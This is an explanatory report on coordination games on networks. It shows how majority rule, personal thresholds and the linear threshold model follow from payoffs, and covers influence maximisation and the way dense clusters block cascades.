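# Coordination Games on Networks: How Behaviour Spreads, and How Majority Rule and Linear Thresholds Follow from the Game

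## A coordination game on every link, and the rule it gives each person

A coordination game on a network is a mathematical model of behaviour that is most useful when the people around you share it. Each person in the network chooses one of two behaviours and gets a payoff for every friend, colleague or trading partner who chooses the same one. Economists and computer scientists use the model to study how a new technology or norm replaces an old one, why it often stops spreading partway, and how few people it takes to start the change.

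This model descends from the threshold model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, in which each person joins in once a large enough fraction of the whole population has done so. Later authors replaced the whole population with the people each person deals with. Much of the economics follows *Contagion* (Morris, 2000), which derives the threshold from payoffs and studies when a behaviour can spread from a small group to everybody. *Network Threshold Games* (Langtry, Taylor and Zhang, 2024) lists the adoption of technologies, the spread of social norms and political protest among the uses of such models.

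### The network and the game

The network consists of people and links between pairs of them. Two linked people are neighbours, whether through friendship, trade or a shared office wall, and *d* is the number of neighbours a person has. Links run both ways, so if your choice matters to me, mine matters to you. Morris points out that this is a substantive assumption, which many of his results need. It would fail for a celebrity and a fan, where the celebrity's choice matters to the fan but not the reverse.

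The two people on each link play the same game, choosing between a new behaviour, A, and an established one, B. If both choose A, each earns *a*; if both choose B, each earns *b*; if they differ, neither earns anything.

| | Neighbour uses A | Neighbour uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **You use A** | *a* | 0 |
| **You use B** | 0 | *b* |

A and B might be two meeting places, two technical standards or two norms of conduct, which are the examples in Sadler's MIT lecture slides, *Economics of Networks*. A person's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from all their links.

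The game also assumes that each person uses the same behaviour with every neighbour. If people could use A with some neighbours and B with others, each link would be a separate two-person game, and a change on one link would have no effect on the next. With a single choice for all neighbours, one neighbour's switch to A can change what is best for a person, and if that person switches too, it can change what is best for people further away. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary, 2026), the newest statement of the game, keeps both this assumption and payoffs that add up across links.

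### The threshold

*Diffusion in Networks*, a set of University at Albany course slides that follow David Easley and Jon Kleinberg's textbook, gives the example of a person with seven neighbours, four using A and three using B. The payoff for each matching neighbour is *a* = 5 for A and *b* = 7 for B. Choosing A earns 4 × 5 = 20 and choosing B earns 3 × 7 = 21, so B is the better choice even though most of the neighbours use A.

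The general rule takes a few lines. Suppose a person has *d* neighbours and a share *p* of them use A. Then *pd* neighbours use A and (1 − *p*)*d* use B. Choosing A earns *a* from each of the first group, which makes *pda*. Choosing B earns *b* from each of the second, which makes (1 − *p*)*db*. A is at least as good as B when

*pda* ≥ (1 − *p*)*db*.

The number of neighbours cancels, leaving *pa* ≥ *b* − *pb*, or *p*(*a* + *b*) ≥ *b*, and therefore

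*p* ≥ *q*, where *q* = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

The threshold *q* is the smallest share of neighbours using A at which A is a best response, meaning a choice with the highest payoff given what the neighbours are doing. In the example, *q* is 7/12 (about 0.583) and the share using A is 4/7 (about 0.571), so A is not a best response.

Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, so doubling both payoffs changes nobody's choice. If A is 99 times as good as B, the threshold *q* is 1/100, and one adopter among a hundred neighbours is enough for a person to choose A. When *a* = *b*, the threshold is one half and the rule becomes majority rule. If links have different weights and each person has their own threshold, the rule becomes the linear threshold model.

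Because *d* cancels, the threshold is a share of a person's neighbours, so people with more neighbours need more of them to use A before they switch. At *q* = 2/5, a person with three neighbours needs two of them to use A, and a person with twenty needs eight. Langtry and colleagues contrast this with a second branch of the literature, in which people wait for a fixed number of neighbours. That rule can also follow from payoffs. If A costs a fixed sum *c* and earns *a* from each neighbour who also has it, while B earns nothing, a person should adopt A once at least *c*/*a* neighbours have done so, regardless of how many neighbours they have in total. The share rule applies when the old behaviour also becomes more valuable as more neighbours use it, as with a language or a file format, and the fixed-number rule applies when it does not, as with doing without a telephone.

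When the share is exactly *q*, both behaviours give the same payoff, so the choice has to be settled by convention. Morris assumes that a tied person adopts the new behaviour. *Diffusion, Influence and Best-Response Dynamics in Networks* (2017) considers both this convention and a conservative one, under which a tied person keeps their current behaviour. The convention seldom matters, because someone with *m* neighbours can only see the shares 0, 1/*m*, 2/*m*, …, 1, and a tie requires *q* to equal one of these exactly. A tiny change in the payoffs removes the tie. The exception is *a* = *b*, where *q* is 1/2 and everyone with an even number of neighbours can face a tie, so results about majority rule can depend on the convention.

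The rule is also short-sighted. People respond to what their neighbours are doing now, or in Morris's version to what they did in the previous period. They do not forecast what others will do or consider that their own switch might lead others to switch. Suppose everyone uses B and A is a hundred times better. The threshold is only 1/101, but nobody has a neighbour using A, so nobody switches. Whatever the payoffs, everyone using B is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no one can gain by switching alone, and so is everyone using A.

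Something outside the game must therefore start the process. Usually this is a group of initial adopters, who use A at the outset for reasons left unexplained. Langtry and colleagues call this somewhat ad hoc and propose instead that some people like A enough to choose it whatever their neighbours do. Their criticism is fair, but their alternative changes little in the mathematics. If everyone else starts with the old behaviour and responds short-sightedly, the process ends in the same kind of equilibrium under either assumption.

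### When a mismatch also pays

Zero for a mismatch is a simplification. Someone who keeps the old behaviour may do tolerably well alone, while someone who tries the new one without a partner may waste the effort. Write u(X, Y) for what a person earns on one link by using X when the neighbour uses Y. With a share *p* of neighbours using A, the average earned per link is *p*·u(A,A) + (1 − *p*)·u(A,B) from choosing A and *p*·u(B,A) + (1 − *p*)·u(B,B) from choosing B. Setting the first at least as large as the second and solving for *p* gives Morris's general formula:

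*q* = [u(B,B) − u(A,B)] / ( [u(B,B) − u(A,B)] + [u(A,A) − u(B,A)] ).

The first bracket is what a person loses by using A with a neighbour who uses B, and the last is what they lose by using B with a neighbour who uses A. Both must be positive, or matching would not be worthwhile and there would be no coordination problem. When mismatches give a payoff of zero, the brackets are *b* and *a*, and the formula becomes *b*/(*a* + *b*) again.

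Now suppose two people who both use A earn 4 each, and two who both use B earn 3 each. If they choose differently, the one using A earns 0 and the one using B earns 3. The formula gives *q* = 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4. A person with four neighbours earns 12 by using B, whatever the neighbours choose. By using A, they earn 4 for each neighbour who also uses it, which is 8 with two such neighbours, 12 with three and 16 with four. The two choices are therefore equally good when three neighbours use A, and A is better only when all four do.

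Everyone would be better off if everyone used A, since each link would give a payoff of 4 instead of 3. But a person whose neighbours split evenly should choose B. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named these two properties in 1988. A behaviour is payoff-dominant if everyone is better off when everyone uses it, and risk-dominant if it is the better choice for a person whose neighbours split evenly. A would be risk-dominant if *q* were below 1/2, but in this game A is payoff-dominant and B is risk-dominant.

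In the basic game, the behaviour with the lower threshold always has the higher payoff, because *b*/(*a* + *b*) is below 1/2 exactly when *a* is larger than *b*. Morris shows that only *q* matters for best responses, so any coordination game of this kind can be replaced by a basic game with the same threshold. The 4-and-3 game above becomes a basic game with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3. People make the same choices in both games, but B looks three times as good as A in the substitute, while in the original everyone is better off if all choose A. Results from the basic game therefore carry over to who switches and when, but not to who ends up better off.

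Risk dominance is the one that matters for the spread of a behaviour. *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* (2010) concludes from Morris's work on infinite networks that a new behaviour must be risk-dominant to spread by best responses from a small start, and that even this may not be enough. The 4-and-3 version of A is not risk-dominant, so it cannot spread this way on any infinite network.

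Real people's choices do not match the definition neatly. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pools eight earlier experiments in which pairs of people played games of this type. Three of the experiments, with 110 participants in all, included the 4-and-3 game, up to a rescaling of the payoffs. In the first round, 60 per cent of these participants chose the behaviour that was better for everyone but riskier. In the eighth round 56 per cent did, with individual sessions ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. Across all the games, more people chose the better behaviour as its threshold fell, but there was no sharp jump at one half. Participants played one partner at a time and had to guess what the partner would do, whereas people in the network model can see their neighbours' current choices.

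### Six people, two steps

The smallest instructive case in the Albany slides has six people, with *a* = 3, *b* = 2 and so *q* = 2/5. Everyone starts with B, and then two people, the starters, switch to A for reasons of their own. Two others, the middle pair, each have three neighbours, namely both starters and one member of the last pair. The last two people are neighbours of each other, and each also has one starter and one member of the middle pair as neighbours, which makes three.

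In the first step, each member of the middle pair sees two of three neighbours using A. This share is above the 2/5 threshold, so A earns more than B (2 × 3 = 6 against 2), and both switch. Each of the last two people sees only one of three neighbours using A, so they stay with B, which earns 4, while A would earn 3. In the second step, the middle pair's switch has raised that share to 2/3, so the last two also switch, and everyone now uses A.

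A chain of switches like this is a cascade, and it is complete when everyone ends with A. The last pair switched only because the starters had first converted somebody else. If *q* had been 1/3 or below, all four would have switched at once, and if it had been above 2/3, nobody would have followed the starters.

The slides assume that nobody who has adopted A goes back, and the assumption matters here. At first, at most a third of each starter's neighbours use A, so each starter's best response is to return to B immediately. They need to keep using A for only one step, because once the middle pair has switched, at least half of each starter's neighbours use A and staying with it is the better choice.

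The same payoffs can also stop a cascade halfway. In another of the slides' networks, A reaches only four of the eight people, because the one person who links the two halves has two neighbours using B and one using A. The suggested remedy is to improve A, raising *a* from 3 to 4, which lowers *q* to 1/3, and the other four people then all switch. But the person in the middle would earn 4 from A and 2 × 2 = 4 from B, and switches only because the slides break ties in favour of A. If tied people kept their current choice, no one else would switch until *a* rose above 4.

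### Matching and learning from others

People also copy one another because other people's choices carry information, even when matching itself brings no benefit. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) covers the standard model, in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something of unknown quality. Each has a private hint, more likely right than wrong, and can see what earlier people chose but not their hints. Suppose Ann adopts, then Bob adopts. Carol infers that Ann's hint was favourable and that Bob's probably was, and this outweighs her own hint even if it is unfavourable. She adopts regardless, and so does everyone after her. Economists call this an information cascade. It differs from a chain of switches in the coordination game because Carol's payoff from adopting depends on the product's quality, not on how many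 others adopt it.

A modest amount of new evidence can overturn an information cascade, because the cascade rests on a couple of early hints. In the coordination game there is nothing to find out, and everyone may know that A is better and still be right to stay with B, because no one gains by moving alone. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young 2016) makes a similar distinction. In a threshold model people respond to how popular an innovation is, and in a learning model they respond to evidence of how well it has worked for those who have it.

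Outside the models, people both learn from others' choices and want to match them. If Bob gains even slightly from matching Ann, he always follows her when his own hint contradicts hers, whereas otherwise he might have tossed a coin, and everyone then follows Ann. In *Understanding Peer Effects in Financial Decisions*, Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues (2012) separated the two motives in a field experiment on investment. They found that people bought an asset partly because they learned something about it from a peer's choice and partly because they valued owning what the peer owned, and both effects were sizeable. An observer who sees only that adopters' friends tend to adopt cannot tell which motive is at work.

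The rest of this report covers consequences of the threshold rule and tests of it. Mathematicians prove what must happen on whole classes of networks if everyone follows the rule. Where a network is too irregular for a proof, researchers simulate the rule on it and count who switches. Evidence on whether people follow the rule comes from laboratory experiments with paid volunteers and from records of who adopted what, and when, in everyday life.

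## Majority rule and linear thresholds as cases of the game

### Two rules stated without payoffs

Social scientists used threshold rules well before anyone derived them from a coordination game on a network. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) arranged 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order along a line to represent people of two colours. Each person wants at least half of their eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to share their colour. At the start, 26 of the 70 are dissatisfied. Dissatisfied people move in turn, from left to right, to the nearest place that meets their demand. After two rounds everyone is content, and the line consists of six single-colour blocks averaging 12 people. On average, 81.5 per cent of a person's neighbours now share their colour, although nobody asked for more than half. On a checkerboard, where neighbours occupy the surrounding squares,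 the average share of like neighbours rises from about half to about four-fifths.

Schelling's model is related to the network game but is not a case of it. Both use the same share rule, but people in the game have fixed neighbours and respond by changing their behaviour, while people in Schelling's model have a fixed colour and respond by changing their neighbours.

Schelling's other model comes closer, because people in it choose between two actions, living in a particular neighbourhood or leaving it. Each person has a limit on the ratio of the other colour to their own. In his first example there are 100 white and 50 black people, and the median person in each group accepts equal numbers. A mixture of 25 and 25 would suit everyone in it, but it attracts outsiders, whose arrival pushes the ratio past someone's limit. The only stable outcomes are a neighbourhood with all the white people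 and no black people, or the reverse.

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, took the idea of a personal threshold from Schelling and applied it to any choice between two actions. In his example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

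If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator breaks the window and nobody follows, because nobody is willing to be the second rioter. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them, although the two crowds are almost identical.

For a general crowd, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is at most *x*, with thresholds now measured as shares. If a share *r*(*t*) is rioting at time *t*, the share rioting one step later is

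*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the process stops at a share *r* for which *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied this to 100 people with bell-shaped thresholds averaging 25. With a standard deviation below about 12.2, the riot never grows beyond about six people. Just above that value it takes in nearly everyone. The average threshold is the same throughout, so it cannot predict the outcome. Chance matters too. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, 37 per cent of them contain no instigator at all.

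Granovetter describes a threshold as the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. For example, rioting becomes safer as the riot grows because the chance of arrest falls. He does not specify these benefits and costs formally, but the coordination game specifies them as payoffs.

### Recovering the rules from payoffs

As the previous section showed, equal payoffs give majority rule. Physicists study a noisy version, the majority-vote model, in which each person goes against the majority with a small fixed probability.

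Differences between people come from differences in payoffs. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, let each person *i* earn *a_i* for matching a neighbour on A and *b_i* for matching on B. Person *i* compares only their own earnings, so the neighbours' payoffs drop out and the calculation runs as before, giving a personal threshold

*q_i* = *b_i*/(*a_i* + *b_i*).

Their example is a network of ten people in which one person starts with A and the other nine have thresholds between 0.1 and 0.7. The starter is central in the network, but would have converted nobody without one neighbour whose threshold is very low. How far A spreads from a well-connected person therefore depends partly on the thresholds of that person's neighbours.

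Links can also differ in weight, with the weight *w_ij* multiplying whatever *i* and *j* earn from the link between them. You may work with one colleague every day and with two others once a month, so that the weights are 3, 1 and 1. If your threshold is 1/2, you should adopt A when neighbours with a total weight of at least 2.5 use it, so the close colleague is enough but the other two together are not. In general, player *i* should adopt A when the weights of the links to neighbours using it add up to at least *q_i* times the total weight of *i*'s links, which is the linear threshold model.

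Granovetter had this rule in another form. He considers someone with a threshold of 50 per cent in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 are rioting. If everyone counts equally, that person stays out. But suppose they have 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and friends count double. The rioters then have a weight of 15 × 2 + 33 = 63 out of a total of 120, or 52.5 per cent, so the person joins.

A fixed cost changes the rule in a different way. Let a person with *d* neighbours pay *c* for using A, perhaps as the price of a device. If *m* of the neighbours use A, choosing A earns *am* − *c* and choosing B earns *b*(*d* − *m*). A is at least as good when *am* − *c* ≥ *bd* − *bm*, which rearranges to

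*m* ≥ (*bd* + *c*)/(*a* + *b*).

With *a* = 3, *b* = 2 and *c* = 5, a person with 20 neighbours needs nine of them (45 per cent) to use A, and a person with five needs three (60 per cent). A person with one neighbour would need 1.4, so never adopts. Without the cost, the threshold would be 40 per cent for everybody. A fixed cost therefore raises the threshold most for people with few neighbours, because they spread it over fewer links. When *b* = 0, the formula reduces to the head count *c*/*a* of the previous section.

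Granovetter's crowd is the case in which everyone is linked to everyone else. With 100 people, each person has 99 neighbours, and someone who waits for *k* others to act needs a threshold share just below *k*/99. Payoffs of *b_i* = *k* − 1/2 and *a_i* = 99 − *b_i* give such a threshold for every *k* from 1 to 99. Granovetter thought it was often inappropriate to assume that everyone responds to everyone else. He cites a study of the 1965 Watts riot in Los Angeles that counted more than 1,850 separate incidents spread over five days and a wide area.

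| Rule | Payoffs and network it needs | Person adopts A when |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | *a* = *b* | at least half of the neighbours use A |
| Common threshold | the same *a* and *b* for all | the share using A is at least *b*/(*a* + *b*) |
| Personal thresholds | personal *a_i* and *b_i* | the share using A is at least *q_i* = *b_i*/(*a_i* + *b_i*) |
| Linear threshold model | personal payoffs and link weights *w_ij* | the weights of neighbours using A sum to at least *q_i* times the total weight |
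| Threshold with a fixed cost | cost *c* of using A | at least (*bd* + *c*)/(*a* + *b*) neighbours use A |
| Head count | cost *c*, and *b* = 0 | at least *c*/*a* neighbours use A |
| Granovetter's crowd | personal payoffs, everyone linked | at least *k* other people use A |

### The equivalence proof

The table matches individual decisions. Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012) prove in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks* that the whole sequence of decisions also matches. In their version, everyone revises at once by choosing the best response to what their neighbours did one step earlier, and anyone may switch in either direction.

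They give person *i* a payoff of 1 − *q_i* for matching a neighbour on A and *q_i* for matching on B. This covers every pair of positive payoffs, since dividing both *a_i* and *b_i* by their sum changes no choice and leaves exactly these two numbers. Now suppose *m* of the *d_i* neighbours used A in the previous step. A is strictly better than B when

(1 − *q_i*)*m* > *q_i*(*d_i* − *m*).

As in the basic game, this simplifies to

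*m* > *q_i d_i*.

So person *i* uses A exactly when more than a share *q_i* of their neighbours used it at the previous step. If the game and the threshold process start from the same arrangement of A and B, everyone makes the same choice in both at step one and, by the same argument, at every later step.

If links have weights, *m* becomes the total weight of the neighbours who used A, and *d_i* becomes the total weight of all the person's links. The algebra does not change. Adam and colleagues resolve ties in favour of the old behaviour. Resolving them in favour of A only changes > to ≥ throughout.

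Conversely, for any list of thresholds *q_i* between 0 and 1, the payoffs 1 − *q_i* and *q_i* define a game whose best responses follow those thresholds.

### In what sense the game is more general

The coordination game generalises majority rule, because it allows any common threshold and majority rule allows only one half. Whether it also generalises the linear threshold model, as authors often say, depends on the version of the game. If everyone has the same payoffs and all links count equally, the game is narrower than the linear threshold model, because everyone has the same threshold. With personal payoffs and link weights, the two give the same dynamics, and neither is more general.

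The linear threshold model allows one-sided influence, in which *j* matters to *i* more than *i* matters to *j*. A game can reproduce this if the two people on a link may value it differently, and *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2021) treats the linear threshold model as a game of this kind. The symmetric weights of Adam and colleagues do not cover this case, and some results about people who can switch back rely on that symmetry. The linear threshold model also allows a person's threshold to exceed the combined weight of all their neighbours, so that the person never adopts A. In the game, such a person needs a payoff penalty for using A, or some other reason to prefer B even when all their neighbours have A.

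The game is useful for more than describing the dynamics. Because thresholds come from payoffs, the model can predict how they change when a firm cuts the price of A or improves it, which a list of thresholds cannot do. In the example with a fixed cost, cutting *c* from 5 to 0 lowers the requirement from three neighbours to two for people with five neighbours, and from nine to eight for people with twenty. A state in which the threshold process comes to rest is also a Nash equilibrium of the game, so people have a reason to stay there. Payoffs also let us ask whether they would be better off in another state. Finally, it is easy to add a third option to a game, such as using both behaviours at some extra cost, whereas a single threshold only separates two.

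### What thresholds reveal about payoffs

Reducing payoffs to a threshold loses information about which outcome is better. The 4-and-3 game of the previous section has the same threshold as a basic game in which the outcomes are ranked differently, and the construction is general. Take the basic game with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, and suppose that every neighbour who uses A also reduces your payoff by 2, whatever you do yourself. Two people who both use A now earn 1 each, and two who both use B still earn 2 each. If one uses A and the other uses B, the A user earns 0 and the B user earns −2. The threshold is still 2/5, because the reduction is the same whether you choose A or B. However, everyone is now better off if all use B, whereas in the basic game everyone was better off if all used A.

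Granovetter makes the same point using the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of the boys did not particularly want to commit crimes, but none could admit it without losing status, so each joined in once others had. Their thresholds for stealing cars were low, and each boy did the best he could given what the others were doing. Most would have preferred a group in which no one stole, but we know this from the interviews and could not have inferred it from the thresholds alone.

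Thresholds are also hard to measure. One method Granovetter suggests is to count how many people adopted before a given person and take that number as the person's threshold. He calls this method tautological because it assigns thresholds to any sequence of adoptions. For example, when it starts to rain, people in a street put up their umbrellas one after another. The method would give the tenth person a threshold of nine, even if all ten were only responding to the rain.

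Even a genuine threshold need not come from a coordination game. Granovetter's examples include rumours, which some people believe only after hearing them from several others. Their thresholds reflect how credulous they are, and they gain nothing by matching others. An experimenter can find a person's threshold by varying the share of neighbours who use A and seeing when the person switches, say at 40 per cent. To learn whether a game produced that threshold, the experimenter would also have to vary the payoffs and check whether the threshold moves as the formula predicts.

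### Instigators and starters who stay put

In Granovetter's model, a person with threshold 0 riots even when nobody else does. The basic game has no such person. A threshold of zero requires *b_i* = 0, which means that matching a neighbour on the old behaviour is worth nothing. Even then, the two choices are tied while no neighbour uses A, and under the tie rule of Adam and colleagues this person adopts A only after a neighbour does.

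A true instigator gets something from A itself. In the fixed-cost formula this is a negative cost: once the benefit is as large as *bd*, the required number of neighbours falls to zero or below. Arditti and colleagues include such benefits systematically. In their model matching is worth the same on either behaviour, and an outside influence *h_i*, which may be positive or negative, pushes person *i* towards A or B. With *W_i* for the total weight of person *i*'s links, the threshold is

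1/2 − *h_i*/(2*W_i*).

If *h_i* is larger than *W_i*, the threshold is negative, and the person uses A regardless of the neighbours. If *h_i* is below −*W_i*, the threshold is above 1, and the person never uses A. Arditti and colleagues call both kinds stubborn. With this addition, the game covers instigators and permanent refusers, whom the linear threshold model represents by assigning them a threshold.

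Most work on the linear threshold model also assumes one-way adoption, whereas people who best-respond can switch back. The two processes agree if the initial adopters keep A throughout and everyone else begins with B. Easley and Kleinberg explain that, because no starter gives up A, the number of a person's neighbours using it can only grow, so anyone who once had reason to switch has at least as much reason to stay. *Diffusion, Influence and Best-Response Dynamics in Networks* adds that the one-way rule matches best responses if ties go to A and the starters always use A, even when B is their best response. The reversible rule matches them if tied people keep their current behaviour, with no special treatment of starters. If the starters can give up A, the cascade can collapse or people can alternate between A and B for ever.

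### Random thresholds and the choice of initial adopters

Computer scientists usually mean something more specific by the linear threshold model. In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003), Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos asked which *k* people a company should win over first to spread a product as widely as possible. In their model, each person gives their neighbours weights that sum to at most 1, and has a fixed threshold drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The thresholds are random because the company doesn't know what individual customers want. People who adopt the product never switch back.

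In terms of the game, the company knows the network but not each person's payoffs. If neighbours with a combined weight of 0.3 use A, a person adopts with probability 0.3. Each person still plays a best response, but the company can only maximise the expected number of adopters. This expected number has a property that the number of adopters lacks when thresholds are fixed.

Suppose Dan has two friends, Eve and Fay, who have no other friends. Dan gives each of them a weight of one half, and each gives Dan a weight of 1. Suppose also that Dan's threshold is 1. If the company recruits Eve, Dan does not follow, and there is one adopter. If it then recruits Fay, Dan follows, and there are three. Recruiting Eve adds one adopter, and then recruiting Fay adds two, so the returns increase.

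Now let Dan's threshold be random. Half the time it is at most 1/2, so Eve alone converts Dan, who converts Fay. The other half, Eve alone converts nobody. Recruiting Eve therefore gives an average of (3 + 1)/2 = 2 adopters. Recruiting Fay as well guarantees all three, which raises the average by only 1. The two recruits still reinforce each other when Dan's threshold is high, but the second is redundant when it is low, so on average the second recruit adds less than the first.

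Kempe and colleagues prove that, on every network, a further recruit never adds more to a larger group of initial adopters than to a smaller group contained in it. The proof replaces the thresholds with random picks. Each person picks at most one neighbour, choosing each with a probability equal to that neighbour's weight, and picks nobody with the remaining probability. Person *i* then adopts if a chain of picks leads from *i* back to an initial adopter.

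The lottery gives the same probabilities as the thresholds. Suppose neighbours with total weight *M* have adopted but *i* has not, and then more neighbours, with total weight *m*, adopt. Person *i*'s threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between *M* and 1, so the chance that it lies between *M* and *M* + *m* is *m*/(1 − *M*). In the lottery, *i* has not picked any of the earlier adopters, so the chance that *i* picked one of the new ones is also *m*/(1 − *M*).

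Once everyone has picked, each recruit reaches a fixed set of people, and a group of recruits reaches everyone in any of their sets. An additional recruit adds only the people the others do not already reach, and enlarging the group can't increase that number. The same is therefore true of the average over all possible picks.

Because returns diminish, a simple method is reliable. The company recruits one person at a time, always choosing whoever adds most to the expected number of adopters, until it has *k* people. Suppose the best possible group of *k* would reach *R* people on average. Adding all its members to the current group would close the gap to *R*, and by diminishing returns their separate gains sum to at least that gap. At least one of them would therefore close at least 1/*k* of it, so the person the company chooses does too. After *k* rounds the remaining gap is at most (1 −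 1/*k*)^*k* times *R*, which is always less than *R*/e, where e is about 2.718. The method thus reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible number. In practice the company must estimate the gains by simulation, which lowers the guarantee by an amount that can be made arbitrarily small. Finding the exact best group is NP-hard, so no fast method exists for all networks unless P = NP.

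Kempe and colleagues tried this on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers, with up to 30 initial adopters. The step-by-step method reached about 18 per cent more people than recruiting the physicists with the most links, and over 40 per cent more than recruiting those closest to everyone else. The most connected people tend to be connected to one another, so recruiting all of them wastes effort. The weights came from counts of joint papers, not from observed influence, so the comparison is evidence about the method but not about how physicists influence one another.

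The guarantee does not hold if thresholds are fixed and known. Kempe and colleagues construct a network in which a very large group of people adopt A only if every member of a smaller group has done so. If a company's *k* recruits convert the entire smaller group, the large group follows. If they miss even one member, almost nobody adopts. Deciding whether *k* recruits are enough to convert the smaller group is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even a small fixed fraction of the best result on every such network.

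Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks*, prove a conjecture of Kempe and colleagues that replaces the condition that thresholds are equally likely to lie anywhere with a weaker one. Suppose each person's probability of adopting is an increasing function of which neighbours have adopted, and each additional neighbour adds no more to that probability than they would have if fewer of the others had adopted. Then the expected spread through the whole network also has diminishing returns, and the 63 per cent guarantee holds.

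In the coordination game, whether each adopting neighbour adds less than the one before depends on how payoffs vary between people. A person adopts A when their threshold is at most the weighted share of neighbours using A, so the probability of adopting at a share *p* is the probability that the threshold is at most *p*. Each neighbour adds less to this probability than the one before if low thresholds are more common than high ones, as when many customers already like A and few are attached to B. The condition fails if most people's thresholds lie close to one half, because the first neighbours to adopt then have almost no effect and those who bring the share past one half have a large one. A company that recruits people one at a time by their immediate gain may then overlook a group that would have been effective together.

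## Proofs for finite networks: which mixtures of behaviour are stable

### When a split is an equilibrium

The threshold rule settles one person's choice once the neighbours have made theirs. A mixture of A and B can last only if the rule leaves everybody where they are. A person using A has no reason to switch if at least a share *q* of their neighbours use A. A person using B has no reason to switch if at most a share *q* use A, which means that at least 1 − *q* use B. So a mixture is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

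- every user of A has at least a share *q* of neighbours using A, and
- every user of B has at least a share 1 − *q* of neighbours using B.

Everyone using A and everyone using B, the two equilibria already mentioned, always qualify. In any other equilibrium A and B coexist.

Two offices have four people each. Everyone works with everyone else in their own office, and one go-between from each office also works with the go-between from the other. The first office uses A and the second uses B. Only the go-betweens could want to switch, and each has four neighbours, three of them in their own office. The one using A has 3/4 of their neighbours using A, and stays if *q* is at most 3/4. The one using B has 1/4 of their neighbours using A, and stays if *q* is at least 1/4. The split is therefore stable for any *q* from 1/4 to 3/4.

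Jackson and Storms (2017), in *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks*, point out that raising *q* makes the condition on users of A harder to meet and the condition on users of B easier. A higher threshold can therefore create equilibria as well as destroy them. In the two offices, raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the split possible, and raising it further to 0.8 makes it impossible.

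Jackson and Storms also group people who behave alike in every equilibrium of a network, and call each group an atom. With *q* = 1/2, each office is an atom. Other atoms contain people who have no link to each other and no friends in common, but who still behave alike because their positions in the network are similar.

### Clusters and complete cascades

We can use the equilibrium condition to check whether a given mixture will last, but not whether a cascade will end in one. Easley and Kleinberg answer the second question using clusters. A cluster of density *p* is a group in which every member has at least a share *p* of their neighbours inside the group. Suppose the initial adopters keep A, everyone else starts with B and has threshold *q*, and ties go to A. The cascade is then complete exactly when there is no cluster of density greater than 1 − *q* among the people who are not initial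 adopters.

Such a cluster stops the cascade. Suppose some of its members did adopt A. When the earliest adopter among them decided, nobody in the cluster was using A, so all of that person's A-using neighbours were outside it. But more than a share 1 − *q* of their neighbours are inside, which leaves less than a share *q* outside. That is too few to make A a best response, so nobody in the cluster can have been the earliest to adopt.

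For the converse, suppose a cascade stops while some people still use B. Each of these holdouts has less than a share *q* of neighbours using A, or they would have switched, so more than a share 1 − *q* of their neighbours use B. Those neighbours are also holdouts, so the holdouts form a cluster of the required density.

The converse nearly restates what it means for a cascade to stop, since the cluster is everyone who has not adopted. The other direction is more useful in advance, because if you can identify one sufficiently dense group, you know that no set of initial adopters outside it, however large, will convert everybody. Such a group need not be a community in the everyday sense, since the union of two clusters of density *p* is also a cluster of density *p*, even if members of one have never met members of the other.

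Easley and Kleinberg illustrate the theorem with a network of 17 people. The payoffs are *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, so *q* = 2/5, and persons 7 and 8 are the initial adopters of A. Persons 5 and 10 switch in the first step, 4 and 9 in the second, and 6 in the third. Then the cascade stops, with seven people using A and ten using B. The ten are persons 1 to 3 on one side of the network and 11 to 17 on the other. Each group is a cluster of density 2/3, which is more than 1 − *q* = 3/5.

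Five of the ten people who hold out, persons 2 and 11 to 14, have a neighbour who uses A, so they can learn about it. They do not switch because too small a share of their neighbours use it. Easley and Kleinberg use this to qualify a well-known idea in sociology, that links between otherwise separate groups are especially valuable because they carry news. Through such a link, a whole group can learn that A exists, but the link seldom makes anyone in the group adopt it.

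A firm selling A could restart the cascade by improving the product. Raising *a* from 3 to 4 lowers *q* to 1/3, and all 17 people end up with A. Only a cluster with density above 2/3 could now stop the cascade, and the two clusters have density exactly 2/3. As in the eight-person network described earlier, this result depends on tied people choosing A.

The firm could also leave the product unchanged and win over one more person. Converting person 12 or 13 brings in everyone from 11 to 17, while converting person 11 or 14 brings in nobody else. After person 11 switches, each of the other six still has more than 3/5 of their neighbours among the holdouts, so the six remain a blocking cluster. After person 12 switches, no blocking cluster is left among persons 11 to 17. Persons 1 to 3 keep B in every case because their cluster is untouched.

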